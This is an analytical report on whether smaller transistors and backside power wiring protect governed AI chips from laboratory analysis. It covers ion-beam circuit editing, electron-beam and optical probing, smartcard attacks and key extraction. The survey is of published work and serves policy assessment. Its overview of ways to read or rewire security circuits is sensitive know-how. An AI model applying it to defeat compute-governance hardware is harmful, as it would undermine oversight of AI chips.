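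The hole comes out wider than the spot partly because the beam has a faint outer fringe that wears away the edges. The ions remove material by knocking atoms out of the surface, a process called sputtering, and in a deep hole some of those atoms settle on the walls before they can escape. Some ions stay in the chip as an impurity, and others disorder the silicon near transistors that the engineer wants to keep working. Rue and Young therefore caution, in *Methodologies for Quantifying Milling Acuity in Focused Ion Beam Systems*, against judging an instrument's milling by its spot size or image resolution.

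The floor of the hole is also hard to keep flat. EAG reports that the crystals in copper wiring are very difficult to remove smoothly. Tungsten mills much more slowly than copper or aluminium, which leaves uneven surfaces, according to a 2025 article in Electronic Device Failure Analysis. On a chip with thin layers, an uneven hole can cut through the target in one corner before reaching it in another.

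Madison and colleagues coated the surface with a hard film of chromium oxide, which blocked the fringe of the beam and made edges up to about six times sharper than the beam alone would produce. They were making small glass lenses and did not try the method at the bottom of a deep hole in a processor.

### Why editing gets harder faster than wires shrink

*Circuit Edit Nanomachining Study using Ne+ & He+ Focused Ion Beam* (Livengood and Tan, 2014) compared how much chips and gallium beams had improved over more than 20 years. Chips had gone from 500 nm to 14 nm, a factor of 36, while the beams had improved about sixfold. The comparison treats "14 nm" as a length, but half the wire pitch on Intel's 14 nm process was 26 nm, so a fairer factor is about 19. Even with that correction, chips improved about three times as much as gallium beams.

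*Focused Ion Beam Technology Challenges for Circuit Edit* (Greenzweig, Drezner and Raveh, 2016) explains why the problem grows so quickly. As an engineer mills downwards, the ions also knock electrons out of the surface, and the instrument uses these electrons to form a live image that shows when to stop. Forming the image therefore also destroys the structures being imaged.

If every dimension on a chip shrinks to 0.7 of its former size, each point of an ion-beam image must cover only 0.49 of its former area to show the wires equally well. A clear image still needs as many ions per point as before, so the beam digs about twice as deep while forming one image. The wires are also only 0.7 times as thick, so relative to their thickness, the beam digs 1/0.7³, or about 2.9, times as far before the engineer can see the result.

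Greenzweig and colleagues concluded that the task had been getting about three times harder with each generation and had reached "the feasibility limit". By the same cube rule, the task becomes nearly six times harder when wires go from 36 nm apart to 20 nm apart, as between the 5 nm and 2 nm rows of the table, if the wires also become thinner in proportion.

An engineer can offset this by getting more image information for each atom removed, which depends partly on the kind of ion. Helium and neon are lighter than gallium and remove fewer atoms per ion. Livengood and Tan report that others had used helium to image details smaller than 0.5 nm and to cut structures smaller than 10 nm in gold, graphene and other thin films. But a thin film has no deep hole and no transistors underneath. Helium ions also travel much further into silicon than gallium ions, so they can cause damage well below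 the cut. Neon falls between the two. Tan and colleagues found that neon gave clearer images than gallium at extremely small currents, but warned that neon ions and their source have limitations.

Caesium is heavier than gallium, but its beam is easier to focus when the source starts from very cold atoms, because they have little sideways motion. Steele, Knuffman and McClelland describe such a source in *New Ion Source for High Precision FIB Nanomachining and Circuit Edit*. Greenzweig, Livengood and colleagues later worked with the instrument's developer, zeroK NanoTech. In *Cs Ion Coldbeam Suitability for Circuit Edit and Additional Nanomachining Applications*, they acknowledged that circuit edit had been losing critical capability on Intel's 10 nm and 7 nm processes, and reported the first successful circuit edits with caesium, on 10 nm Intel processors.

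Intel's 10 nm process has wires as close together as 36 nm, the same spacing as in the table's 5 nm row. The edits therefore suggest that a better beam had moved the feasibility limit, though the researchers give no success rate and do not say which wires they cut. Adding a connection remains a separate difficulty. When the researchers used a caesium beam to deposit tungsten, with a process they had not yet optimized, three quarters of the atoms in the deposit were carbon.

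### Putting the beam in the right place

A smaller beam spot does not improve how accurately the instrument steers the beam, so even a perfectly sharp beam can cut the wrong wire. *Patterning in an Imperfect World* (Scheffler, Livengood and colleagues, 2016) examined this problem for advanced applications of ion beams at the 14 nm node. *Bits, Bandwidth, and Beam Placement Accuracy* (Phaneuf and Lagarec, 2023), by two of the same researchers, later described that work as characterizing the limits of beam placement and control in advanced circuit editing.

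Phaneuf and Lagarec trace placement errors partly to the electronics. A converter turns each position in the computer's pattern into a steering voltage, and it can produce only a fixed number of voltages. A 16-bit converter, for example, has 65,536 steps. If those steps span a field 200 µm wide, each one moves the beam by about 3 nm, and the steps are not quite equal. Electrical noise adds to the error, and so does moving the beam faster than the electronics can follow.

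In *Do you know where your focused ion beam is?*, Madison, Copeland and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology measured how large such errors can be. They milled a grid of small holes over a field of that width and compared the holes' positions with the design. Some were more than 2 µm out of place, enough to span 100 wires at the 2 nm node. After they mapped and corrected the errors, the typical error fell to about 9 nm in each direction, although a few holes were still about 40 nm off.

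If aiming errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 9 nm, a beam aimed at one wire will land closer to a neighbouring wire about 5% of the time when the wires are 36 nm apart, and 27% of the time when they are 20 nm apart. Circuit-edit operators should do better, because they work in smaller fields and align the beam on features near the target.

### Electron beams in a vacuum

Electrons can also be focused far more finely than light. A 1,000-electronvolt electron has a wavelength of about 0.04 nm, which is smaller than an atom. In practice, the resolution depends on lens quality, how far electrons scatter inside the chip, and how much current the measurement needs.

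To read a voltage, the analyst aims the beam at a wire and counts the electrons it knocks out. A wire at a positive voltage pulls some of them back, so fewer reach the detector. Kirby and Gu say this method has ten times finer resolution than optical methods, which is physically plausible. Ten times finer than 200 nm would be 20 nm, which is less than half the distance between gates at the 2 nm node and equal to the distance between the finest wires.

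Another advantage of electrons over ions is that they remove almost no material. If a reading is too noisy, the analyst can average many repeated readings without having to finish before the beam removes the target. A large dose can still disturb sensitive transistors.

Air scatters electrons, so the chip has to run in a vacuum, where no air carries away its heat. A large AI accelerator can give off more than a kilowatt at full load, and its cooler normally covers the face the analyst wants to reach. Endrinal and Goh's list of drawbacks also includes the lack of a direct connection to production test equipment and the need for extensive sample preparation. The beam penetrates only a short distance, so the analyst has to remove material until the target is close to the surface.

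These conditions make electron-beam probing slow and expensive, but most of them would apply to a 28 nm chip too. An analyst can also reduce the heat by running the chip slowly or keeping most of it idle. An analyst interested only in a small security circuit may be able to leave the rest of the accelerator idle, if the chip will start in that state.

### Structures that stay large

Only some parts of a chip use the finest pitches. The long upper wires stay wide because halving both a wire's width and its thickness quadruples its resistance, which wastes power and delays signals. An engineer who can make a change on an upper layer therefore has a much larger target than one who has to reach the transistors.

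Chips usually store permanent data, such as a secret key or a licence provider's public key, in fuses. Some fuses store a bit when a current breaks a thin link, and others when a voltage breaks down an insulator. Both types need transistors sturdy enough to supply that current or withstand that voltage, so fuses cannot shrink as far as ordinary logic.

Static memory, which holds data while the chip is running, has also shrunk slowly. Each cell relies on a balance between six transistors, and small random differences between them can make it unreliable. TSMC's densest cell occupies 0.021 square micrometres on both its 5 nm process and N3E, its mainstream 3 nm process. A 200 nm infrared spot covers about one and a half of these cells, and a 110 nm visible spot covers less than half of one.

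A designer can run a sensitive signal through the smallest wires, but cannot always keep a secret out of larger structures. *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (Krachenfels, Kiyan and colleagues, 2021) reports extracting keys from chips as recent as the 20 nm node. It notes that even a key in well-protected permanent storage has to pass into ordinary memory cells before the chip can use it. Those cells will often be larger and more regular than the surrounding logic.

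### Which techniques physics limits

Of the three beams, only light has a wavelength too long to resolve the newest transistors. Even with better lenses, infrared light cannot separate neighbouring gates at 5 nm or 2 nm, and visible light comes close only if the silicon is thinned so much that the chip could be damaged. Optical probing can still work on these nodes, but only if the target is large or the analyst can make it stand out from its neighbours.

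Electron-beam probing faces no comparable barrier at 2 nm. Vacuum, heat and access to the target make it difficult, but a laboratory can overcome all of these with enough preparation. Ion-beam editing falls between the other two methods. The ions' wavelength is short enough, but every ion that helps form the image also removes material, so the margin for error shrinks much faster than the wires do. Better ion sources can recover some of that margin, as a caesium source did on Intel's 10 nm chips. Smaller features therefore protect a governed chip more against rewiring of its smallest circuits than against reading of them.

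## How earlier changes in chip construction were met

Analysts have lost a favourite tool to changes in chip construction several times since the 1980s. In the late 1990s, for example, processor makers began to mount their chips face down, which hid the wires analysts had been probing. These episodes test the economic argument, because if chipmakers cannot do without fault-finding, a replacement should have appeared quickly each time.

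### Needles, electron beams and layers of metal

In the early 1980s, engineers generally measured voltages inside a chip by touching its wires with fine tungsten needles. *Voltage Measurement by Electron-Beam Probing* reports that once the wires shrank to 2 µm and below, the needles were much too large and typically damaged the chip's surface. An electron beam could take the same measurement without touching the chip. Its developers had anticipated the problem, so chipmakers may hardly have had to wait for a replacement.

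Here small size alone made a tool unusable, but only for a time. Electronic Design's *Bringing Mechanical Probing Out of the Stone Age* describes a later instrument that used a focused ion beam to mill down to buried signals so that its needles could reach them. Today's nanoprobers touch single transistors in 2 nm circuits.

The electron beam had a different weakness. It could read a wire only if nothing covered it. *An Overview of Advanced Failure Analysis Techniques for Pentium and Pentium Pro*, by Yeoh, Lim and colleagues, describes how this became a problem at Intel. Analysts had traced faults in 386 processors largely through long sessions of electron-beam probing. By 1998 the Pentium II had five metal layers, and the upper ones hid most of the local signals, which ran only in the bottom two. Milling holes down to those signals took many hours and risked damaging the chip.

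Intel responded by building more of the analysis into the processor. One feature captured internal signals at a chosen moment and sent them out through the test port. It covered about 200 signals on the original Pentium of 1993 and about 2,000 on the Pentium Pro of 1995. Another froze the chip's main memory arrays so that analysts could copy out their contents. Analysts then compared the data from both with a simulation of the whole processor to find where the two diverged. According to Yeoh and colleagues, finding a fault took 31 days on average with probing and 15 days without it, and the new method located the defect correctly more than 95% of the time. These are Intel's own figures, given without the number of chips analyzed, but some improvement is plausible because the new method skipped probing, the riskiest step.

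The chipmaker kept pace, and even gained speed, without a better beam. If the designer left the memory feature open after sale, an attacker could copy out a key without needing the simulation.

### The move to the backside

Flip-chip packaging was a more abrupt change. It placed the die face down on solder bumps, which buried the wiring under hundreds of micrometres of silicon. Wilhite, Pabbisetty and colleagues (1998), in *Failure Analysis of Advanced Microprocessors through Backside Approaches*, wrote that it had helped make conventional techniques "inapplicable" and forced analysts to work from the back of the die.

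In the second quarter of 1998, Yeoh and colleagues wrote that instruments for probing through the backside were "still not widely available". That October, Schlumberger, an oil-services company that also made test equipment, launched one. *Diagnostic System Probes Flip-Chip Devices Through Silicon* (1998) describes it as an infrared laser system for chips down to the 0.18 µm generation, with prices starting at $1.9 million. Intel had been working on the same idea, and *Laser voltage probe (LVP)* (Yee, Paniccia and colleagues, 1999) presented a laser method for reading signals through the silicon of packaged microprocessors. Travis Eiles, a member of that team, was still trying to improve the method with yellow light in 2016.

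Other laboratories developed other ways to examine circuits through the silicon. Hand's *Imaging Diagnoses Complex Chips* reports that James Tsang and Jeffrey Kash at IBM recorded the brief pulse of infrared light that a transistor emits when it switches. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, developed a method that warms one small spot at a time with an infrared laser and detects changes in the chip's power demand, which indicate a flaw. Its *Sandia’s new integrated circuit failure analysis technique is fastest ever* describes the method as working from either face of the chip and announces a licence for an equipment maker to sell it. Commercial demand therefore did not fund the development of every replacement, although it brought this one to market.

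Antoniou writes in *FIB technology keeps pace with process and packaging developments* that circuit editing of flip-chip parts "almost vanished", and compares the task to brain surgery through the patient's feet. These parts had to be edited from the back, which is blank, and an ion beam can image only surfaces. Micrion, the toolmaker where Antoniou worked, added an infrared microscope to find the target through the silicon and a much faster way of removing material. Its instrument could dig a trench 230 µm deep in about 20 minutes. Antoniou's claim that the results "surpassed expectations" is marketing, but backside editing did last, and Intel's engineers were still using it when they tried out a neon beam on 22 nm chips.

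A commercial prober for flip-chip packages was on sale within months of Intel's complaint, but the new backside tools took longer to work well. In *VLSI Design for Functional Failure Analysis in the < 90 nm and Flip-Chip Era*, Weizman and Baruch put their resolution at about 1 µm with standard lenses, wide enough to cover several gates of a 90 nm chip. Solid immersion lenses improved on that. Laser probing was also slow. According to a 2016 article in ASM International's trade magazine, it read one transistor or circuit node at a time, so engineers first used it mainly to check designs, where they already knew which node they wanted. Searching for an unknown defect became practical with a later version that scanned the laser over a whole area and picked out everything switching at a given frequency. At ASM International's 2008 failure-analysis symposium, ten years after the first commercial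 instrument, the toolmaker DCG Systems and IBM presented what they called next-generation laser voltage probing.

Chip designers helped as well. Electronic Design's *a tool for advanced failure analysis* cites a paper by Livengood and Medeiros on designing flip-chip circuits that are easier to probe and edit. A designer can leave such aids out around a security circuit, which would make an attacker's job harder than the chipmaker's own record suggests.

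### Fins, and Intel's warning about 7 nm

Intel's change from flat transistors to upright fins, at 22 nm in 2011, did not make any of these methods unusable. The contents list of ASM International's *47th International Symposium for Testing and Failure Analysis* (2021) includes a paper on using laser probing and other techniques to find faults in 16 nm and 7 nm chips, both generations with fins. The threat to optical methods in these years was the crowding of transistors under the laser spot, which would have happened with flat transistors too.

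Intel evaluated its failure-analysis tools before its 10 nm process was ready. In 2015, Rahman and colleagues reported promising results on test chips but called for better tools at 7 nm. They started from the premise that the tools' resolution must keep up with shrinking devices if the tools are to be useful in developing a process. Intel did not make 10 nm processors in volume until 2019, about four years after the evaluation, though some of that lead came from delays to the process. The evaluation is limited as evidence because test chips are usually simpler than processors, and their designers want analysts to be able to reach the circuits.

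Three years later, *Thermal Exposure Effects of Backside Thinned Flip-Chip Device on Visible Light Probing* (2018) supported the warning, reporting that the demands of sample preparation were greatly hindering the adoption of visible-light probing. So the obvious successor to infrared probing existed but was not in general use.

The 2021 paper on 7 nm chips fits Intel's promising result for 10 nm and doesn't test the warning about Intel's own 7 nm, because the same node name can mean different wire spacing at different companies. "16 nm" is TSMC's name for one of its processes, so the paper's 7 nm chips were probably TSMC's too. The finest wires on TSMC's 7 nm process are about as far apart as those on Intel's 10 nm.

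A better clue is a 2021 paper from the same symposium, co-written by Martin von Haartman, one of the engineers behind the 2015 evaluation. It describes removing silicon selectively for "advanced electron beam probing". Analysts had lost the ability to probe the wires with an electron beam in the 1990s, and they were now bringing the technique back by working through the other side of the chip. Intel's 7 nm process, by then renamed Intel 4, reached customers at the end of 2023. If electron-beam probing was the improvement Intel needed, its engineers had several years to get it working, but they needed a different kind of instrument, not just a sharper laser.

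### Magnetic imaging of an 8 nm chip

Some researchers have tried measuring magnetic fields instead of using light or charged beams to probe the chip. Electric currents produce these fields, which pass through silicon and most chip metals. In *Vector Magnetic Current Imaging of an 8 nm Process Node Chip*, Oliver, Martynowych and colleagues (2022) used a small diamond plate whose fluorescence changes with the magnetic field around it. They laid it on the back of an Nvidia GA106, a graphics processor with 13 billion transistors made on Samsung's 8 nm process, and photographed the fluorescence. An analyst can use such an image to work out where current is flowing.

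The microscope resolves about 1 µm; the "8 nm" in the title refers to the chip. The researchers imaged test-port wires 11 µm wide, each wide enough to fit more than 200 of that generation's finest wires side by side. Even with wires this wide, they had to thin the silicon to 5 µm and subtract a second image taken with no current, because magnetized nickel near the solder bumps swamped the signal. They also had layout drawings showing where the wires ran.

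The researchers were addressing the stacking of dies and the new layers of metal on the back, which block infrared light, so their work should not be counted as an example of a tool keeping pace with transistors. Established infrared methods also cannot detect a completely broken wire, and Oliver and colleagues hoped to do that in future. An engineer might use a microscope of this kind to find which die in a stack has a short circuit, but reading one bit of a key from an individual logic gate would require far finer resolution.

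### Smartcards: small size as a defence

Attackers had to cope with the same changes on smaller budgets and without the design files. Their history is best documented for smartcards, the single-chip computers in bank cards, mobile phone SIMs and pay-TV decoders. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, tells it in *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*. In 1986, while working in banking, he asked a smartcard vendor what made the product secure. The vendor answered that the machinery needed to make one cost $20 million. Industry executives later told him that no customer would pay for serious security until about 1995. Until then, vendors had relied on the small size of the devices, the obscurity of the design and the difficulty of obtaining chip-testing tools.

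Relying on testing tools being inaccessible worked while nobody had much to gain from breaking into a card. A person who broke into their own SIM card could only run up calls on their own account. Satellite television changed that, because many Europeans wanted channels that broadcasters had no right to sell in their country. Anderson attributes the change partly to *Star Trek*, which became an encrypted programme in 1993. Pirates began to probe the cards with needles, using the kind of equipment chipmakers used for testing, which anyone could buy second-hand. Others read voltages with university electron microscopes. By the late 1990s, some were paying commercial laboratories to reconstruct the circuits.

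Smaller features did help defenders. Anderson reports that needle probing became steadily harder as features shrank, and attackers turned to optical methods. Sandia had described how to read a voltage with a laser in 1995, and from 2001 Anderson's colleague Sergei Skorobogatov made optical attacks cheap and effective. By 2007, vendors were using 0.18 and 0.13 µm processes, typically with seven metal layers, and optical attacks from the front had also become difficult. Anderson attributes this more to the metal layers than to the feature size. He saw the rear side and memory as the two remaining weak points at the time. Chipmakers' laboratories had begun examining chips from the rear about nine years earlier.

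Smartcards have never been leading-edge chips, which seriously weakens the comparison with AI chips. Anderson puts most of the cards current in 2019 at about 90 nm and the smallest at about 65 nm. By then TSMC was making 7 nm chips in volume, and 90 nm had been the leading edge some fifteen years before. Attackers who kept up with smartcards used tools that had had years to mature, get cheaper and reach the second-hand market. A governed AI chip made on a new process would be exposed mainly to tools that are also new.

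A large processor's gate count also makes it expensive to reverse-engineer, regardless of how fine its geometry is. Anderson gives a price of 30 cents per gate for reverse engineering in China, or about $30,000 for a typical smartcard with 100,000 gates. At that rate, a circuit of a billion gates would cost $300 million. The attacker would need only the security circuit, but would have to find it first. In 2000, Sony hid the authentication logic for the PlayStation 2 in the console's graphics chip. Makers of unlicensed accessories did catch up, but they needed several years and millions of dollars to do so.

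Wang, Forte and colleagues (2017), in *Probing Attacks on Integrated Circuits*, are more pessimistic than Anderson's history supports. They expected attackers to turn to focused ion beams, which would keep improving for failure analysis while less invasive attacks either failed to scale or met inexpensive countermeasures. They called the capabilities of ion beams "almost limitless". But a year earlier, Greenzweig and colleagues at Intel had reported that circuit edit was at the limit of feasibility, and engineers who depend on a tool are probably better judges of its limits. Wang and colleagues are more persuasive on cost, since an attacker could rent an instrument for a couple of hundred dollars an hour. They are also more persuasive on defence, since they knew of no countermeasure that adequately protected the chip's backside.

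### How far the record can be trusted

Almost all the evidence in this history comes from people who had found a replacement method. The 2021 symposium's contents list has dozens of papers on locating, imaging and exposing defects, but no title is about a laboratory giving up on a method or failing to find a fault. An engineer with an unsolved case has little to present, and a chipmaker has good reason not to disclose that it cannot debug its own product. The success rate therefore cannot be calculated from published successes.

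The same people also have a reason to exaggerate the obstacle. Antoniou describes flip-chip packaging as seemingly "insurmountable" a few lines before introducing an instrument that overcomes the problem. Researchers presenting a new method often begin by calling the old ones inadequate. Some of the recorded crises may have been milder than they sound, which would make the recoveries less impressive.

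Sales are evidence less open to these distortions. Intel, IBM and others kept making face-down processors with more and more layers of metal and sold them in enormous numbers, so they must have found the faults somehow. But sales don't show which tools they used, and at Intel in 1998 much of the fault-finding was done by simulation.

The obstacle was also usually access. Metal layers hid the wires from electron beams, and packaging hid the front of the die from every probe. Feature size was the deciding obstacle for tungsten needles at 2 µm and later for infrared light around 10 nm, and both times analysts switched to a finer probe, an electron beam. This record gives little reason to expect that small features alone will stop laboratories from reading a chip. It is less reassuring about speed and cost, since visible-light probing was still struggling for acceptance two years after Intel's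 engineers had shown that it worked.

When a change in chip construction blocked analysts' access, they used a route that the new design had left open. Flip-chip packaging blocked access to the front of the die but left the back as bare silicon. Laser probers, emission microscopes, backside edits and Skorobogatov's rear-side attacks all depended on that exposed silicon. Backside power delivery removes this access, so the quick recovery of 1998 is a weaker precedent for the newest chips than it first appears.

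## Backside power and 2 nm-class chips: what analysts predicted and what has been shown

Since the late 1990s, most tools for working on a live processor have worked through the bare silicon on its back. Intel's 18A process covers that silicon with power wiring, and TSMC plans to do the same on A16, the process that follows its 2 nm generation. This wiring nearly prevents optical probing. Both processes also use gate-all-around transistors, which are partly hidden from light. These transistors make optical probing less effective, but to a lesser degree, and a chip can have them without the backside wiring.

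### Gate-all-around transistors

In a transistor, current runs from a source to a drain through a silicon channel, and the voltage on the gate turns the current on or off. The gate of a fin transistor covers three sides of the channel. In a gate-all-around transistor, the channel is a stack of thin silicon sheets, and the gate covers all four sides of each sheet. The gate therefore controls the current better, and less leaks through when the transistor is off.

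The gate contains metal, which keeps light out of the channel. Endrinal and Goh, in a 2023 column for *Electronic Device Failure Analysis*, thought laser probing could still work because light would probably still reach the source and drain on either side. Engineers were still looking into this in 2026. ASM International's programme for a 7 October symposium session, *Die Level Fault Isolation I*, lists a talk by IBM engineers on using a laser to image voltages in nanosheet devices.

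The destructive last step of failure analysis depends less on the node. An overview of the EDFAS roadmap in Electronic Device Failure Analysis estimates that an analyst must examine a cube about 50 nm on a side, at atomic resolution, to see a whole gate-all-around transistor. The roadmap's contributors do not expect this cube to shrink in later generations, because chipmakers will make transistors narrower partly by building them taller.

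### How the power wiring blocks the back

On a conventional chip, power enters at the top of the wiring and passes down through every layer to the transistors. The voltage drops in the fine lower wires. The power wiring also takes up space that signals could use, at least 20% of the routing resources according to imec, a Belgian research centre for chip technology. Backside power delivery supplies power from the other side of the transistors, leaving the front for signals.

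Electronics360's *Debugging backside power delivery* (2025) describes the extra manufacturing steps. After building the transistors and signal wiring, the chipmaker may bond the wafer to a second one for support. The chipmaker then thins the original silicon to less than 100 nm, makes vertical connections through the remaining silicon, and lays the power wiring on top.

Optical probing fails on a chip with backside power because the metal power wires reflect most of the infrared laser light before it reaches a transistor. A sharper lens would not help, and the analyst cannot simply remove the wires because the chip needs them to run.

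The metal power wiring on the back of the chip also obstructs circuit edits made from that side. It hides the target from the engineer's infrared microscope, and a trench dug through it cuts power to the circuit the engineer wants to test.

Working from the front instead of the back is difficult. Power now enters through the back, so the back normally faces the circuit board and the support wafer on the front faces the cooler. After taking off the cooler, an analyst has to remove the support wafer and then get past the coarse upper signal layers to reach the fine ones.

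Chipmakers are unlikely to give up backside power to make their analysts' work easier. VLSI Symposium's *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026) gives TSMC's figures for A16 against N2P, an improved version of its 2 nm process. A16 is 8% to 10% faster at the same power, or uses 15% to 20% less power, and fits 8% to 10% more circuitry into the same area. Intel's engineers report a larger gain at low voltage in Semiconductor Engineering's *VLSI 2026*, a post about Intel's 18A. Frequency was about 30% higher than with fin transistors at around 0.5 volts, although that figure combines the gains from the new transistors and the new wiring.

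### Which chips have it in late 2026

Intel has sold Panther Lake laptop processors, made on its 18A process, since January 2026. They have both gate-all-around transistors and backside power. TSMC's 2 nm process also has gate-all-around transistors but keeps its power wiring on the front, so the computing dies of AMD's MI455X accelerator, which are made on that process, still have bare silicon on their backs.

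TSMC's 2 nm process does not have backside power, but its A16 process will. As of April 2026, TSMC planned to start mass production of A16 in the fourth quarter of that year, and the title of its symposium paper names AI as one of the intended uses. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Backside Power Delivery Creates Fab Tool, Thermal Dissipation Barriers*, all the leading-edge foundries plan to offer backside power at 2 nm and below. Backside wiring might give a good deal of protection to a governed AI chip made on A16, but would give none to one made on TSMC's 2 nm process.

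### What the profession predicted

EDFAS began publishing its failure-analysis roadmap in 2023, when backside power was still a plan. The roadmap's overview predicted that PowerVia, Intel's version of backside power, would reduce access to the circuitry. It noted that fault localization and circuit edit both rely on optical access through the back of the chip, and it named no ready replacement.

*EDFAS FA Technology Roadmap Die-Level Roadmap Council (DLRC) Post-Isolation Domain Technical Report* (Narang, Chuan and colleagues, 2023) covers the methods analysts use once they have narrowed a fault to a small area. Summarizing that work in *Electronic Device Failure Analysis*, Zhang singles out circuit edit, which the council expected "to face the greatest challenge" from buried power rails, which are power lines sunk below the transistors and usually fed by backside wiring. The council asked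 for new ways to reach transistor-level wiring, better imaging inside deep holes and better control of the gases used to deposit new connections.

The council also warned that nanoprobing a single isolated transistor above a buried power rail "may no longer be feasible". Zhang reports that even without buried rails, smaller transistors make it harder to land several needles at once on the right terminals. In their column, Endrinal and Goh expected backside power to impede most optical fault-localization methods, and saw electron-beam probing "making a comeback" as a result.

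Two years later, in 2025, Endrinal told Semiconductor Engineering that failure analysis "is not advancing as fast as the technology itself", and that good engineers were "limping along" with what they had. The magazine also reported that debugging was taking longer and factories were slower to learn why their yields were low. Endrinal's employer, Google, designs its own AI processors and sells no analysis instruments, so she was speaking as a customer for those instruments.

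According to Electronics360, design teams are already adding debugging features like those she has called for, such as test access points and sections whose power an engineer can switch from outside the chip. The October 2026 symposium also has a panel on the subject, ASM International's *Design for Analysis* (2026), with moderators from AMD and Nvidia.

### Finding faults through the metal

Intel had the most urgent need for a solution. In *Comprehensive Fault Isolation Technologies for the Gate-All-Around Transistor and Backside Power Delivery*, Senger, Posada and colleagues (2025) presented a complete sequence for localizing faults in chips with both changes. It combines new probing methods, advanced chip preparation and better electrical diagnosis, and they say it made yield improvement possible on these processes. Their abstract does not identify the chips or give the number that survived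 preparation. Two of the paper's 24 authors, Martin von Haartman and Baohua Niu, had also contributed to the 2023 report on post-isolation methods that warned of the problem.

In *Effective Fault Isolation Beyond 2nm Programmable Logic by Dynamic ELITE* (2025), Lay Lay Goh and Jiajun Wu used lock-in thermography to localize a functional failure in programmable logic (circuitry that a customer can configure after manufacture) on a 2 nm process with backside power. In lock-in thermography, the analyst switches a circuit on and off at a steady rate, and a thermal camera detects the warmth that rises and falls at the same rate. Metal blocks light but conducts heat, so the signal still reaches the surface.

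The chip was connected to a tester and running a test pattern, so it still worked at this stage. Goh and Wu then took it apart through the backside metal to reach the transistors' source and drain regions. This would have permanently disabled the chip.

Thermography has coarse resolution because its cameras usually detect wavelengths of 3 to 5 µm. At 4 µm and a numerical aperture of 0.8, the resolution formula gives about 3 µm, and a spot that wide covers about 2,600 transistors at 2 nm-class pitches. An analyst can locate the centre of a warm spot more precisely than its width, but heat also spreads sideways on its way out. Thermography can show which block of a chip is malfunctioning, but it cannot read the value on a particular wire.

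Intel has since tried X-rays, which pass through metal. Oh, Wang and von Haartman describe the work in *X‑Ray Assisted Device Alteration for 3DIC with Gate‑All‑Around Transistors* (2026). The method works like laser-assisted device alteration but uses an X-ray beam instead of a laser. On a complex chip with gate-all-around transistors and backside power, they scanned a beam about 1.6 µm wide in steps as small as 0.25 µm. They traced a defect in a scan chain to particular storage cells and checked the location against a heat-based method. They believe this is the first such result on a chip of this kind.

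The chip has to work during the scan, but Oh and colleagues found that the X-ray dose builds up and slows the transistors, so an analyst cannot scan indefinitely. With longer exposures, they also disturbed a working die underneath another one in a stack. The beam covers several hundred transistors at once, but it still matters to security designers because it can alter a circuit's timing without anyone cutting into the metal.

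Terahertz reflectometry is at an earlier stage. The analyst sends a very short electrical pulse into one of the chip's contacts and times the echo to find how far along the path a wire is broken. Laboratories already use it to find faults in packages. *Recent Developments in EOTPR Towards a Fully Automated Tool* (White, Alton and colleagues, 2025) describes two cases in which it localized faults within a die. The paper proposes the method for chips with backside power, but its abstract does not claim a result on one. The method needs an electrical path to the fault but does not require opening the die, so the chip can survive it. It locates damaged wiring and does not read data.

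### Nanoprobing at 2 nm

*SEM-based Nanoprobing and Active Voltage Contrast in Advanced GAA Device FA* shows, in three 2 nm cases, that analysts can place needles on single gate-all-around transistors. They first probed chosen points on the lowest metal layer, then the contacts of isolated transistors. Analysts have to remove the wiring above to reach these points, so the chip as a whole no longer runs. They measured what remained, then cut a slice for the electron microscope.

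These cases probably do not test the council's warning about buried power rails. The abstract does not mention backside power, and the analysts began by collecting the faint light that defects emit, which would be difficult through a layer of power wiring.

They also do not establish how often nanoprobing succeeds. Thermo Fisher Scientific's figure of more than 90% is for finding the defect at the end of a destructive process, so even if it is right, it does not apply to reading a running chip. Specialists are also more concerned about the newest designs than the figure suggests. Electronic Device Failure Analysis' *ISTFA 2025 Focused Ion Beam (FIB) User Group* (2026) includes a report on a November 2025 meeting of more than 100 nanoprobing users. The chairman, from the company Tiptek, opened the meeting by listing gate-all-around transistors, backside power and intermittent faults as current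 challenges.

### The return of electron-beam probing

Electron-beam probing is the method most likely to let analysts read individual wires in these chips, and Intel started to revive it well before 18A. *High Spatial and Energy Resolution Fault Isolation by Electron Beam Probing* (Joshi, Tong and colleagues, 2020) describes an instrument Intel built that could map where a chosen signal was switching and disturb transistors with the beam. By October 2024, Intel was applying both techniques to backside power, according to the title of *E-Beaming Probing and E-beam-Assisted Devices Alteration (EADA) for Fault Isolation in PowerVia* (Huening, Tong and colleagues, 2024). Two of that paper's authors work for Thermo Fisher Scientific.

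Vickers, Freeman and Leslie, who develop and market these instruments at Thermo Fisher Scientific, explain in a 2023 article in Electronic Device Failure Analysis why the modern version is harder to build than the old one. Since the 1990s, chip features have shrunk about a hundredfold and operating voltages have fallen to a fifth of what they were. An instrument now needs a resolution of around 10 nm, which requires a weaker beam, so it collects fewer electrons. The lower voltages also produce a smaller signal.

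A 400-picoampere beam delivers about 2,500 electrons to a point in one microsecond. Vickers and colleagues calculate that the random noise in such a measurement is equivalent to 140 millivolts on a metal wire and 320 millivolts on silicon. Comparing two images combines the noise from both, so a 1-volt change between them is about five times the noise on metal and twice the noise on silicon. At 0.5 volts, where Intel reports its largest gains, those ratios fall to about 2.5 and 1. The noise falls with the square root of the number of electrons, so collecting four times as many would restore the original ratios.

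An analyst can compensate for weak signals by measuring for longer, provided the chip keeps repeating the same operation. To record a signal switching at 666 MHz, Vickers and colleagues fired one very short pulse of electrons in each run of the test and combined the results of several hundred pulses for each point on the curve, which took several minutes in total. This method suits an engineer whose test pattern fails the same way every time, but it is much slower for an event that happens once each time the chip starts.

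In 2023 the instruments could follow signals up to 2 GHz, and Vickers and colleagues expected to reach 6 GHz. The October 2026 symposium includes a paper on recording signals at video rate, which suggests that speed is improving. The paper has authors from Intel, Thermo Fisher Scientific and Nvidia, so a leading designer of AI chips is helping to develop the method.

TSMC is also working on fault isolation for chips with backside power. *Die Level Fault Isolation* (Ke, Tsai and Lin, 2025), a poster by two TSMC engineers and one from Thermo Fisher Scientific, covered electron-beam probing of one such device. Its authors first called the process 2 nm, then changed the name to A16. The published summary records only that change and gives no results, so it is evidence of an attempt but not of success.

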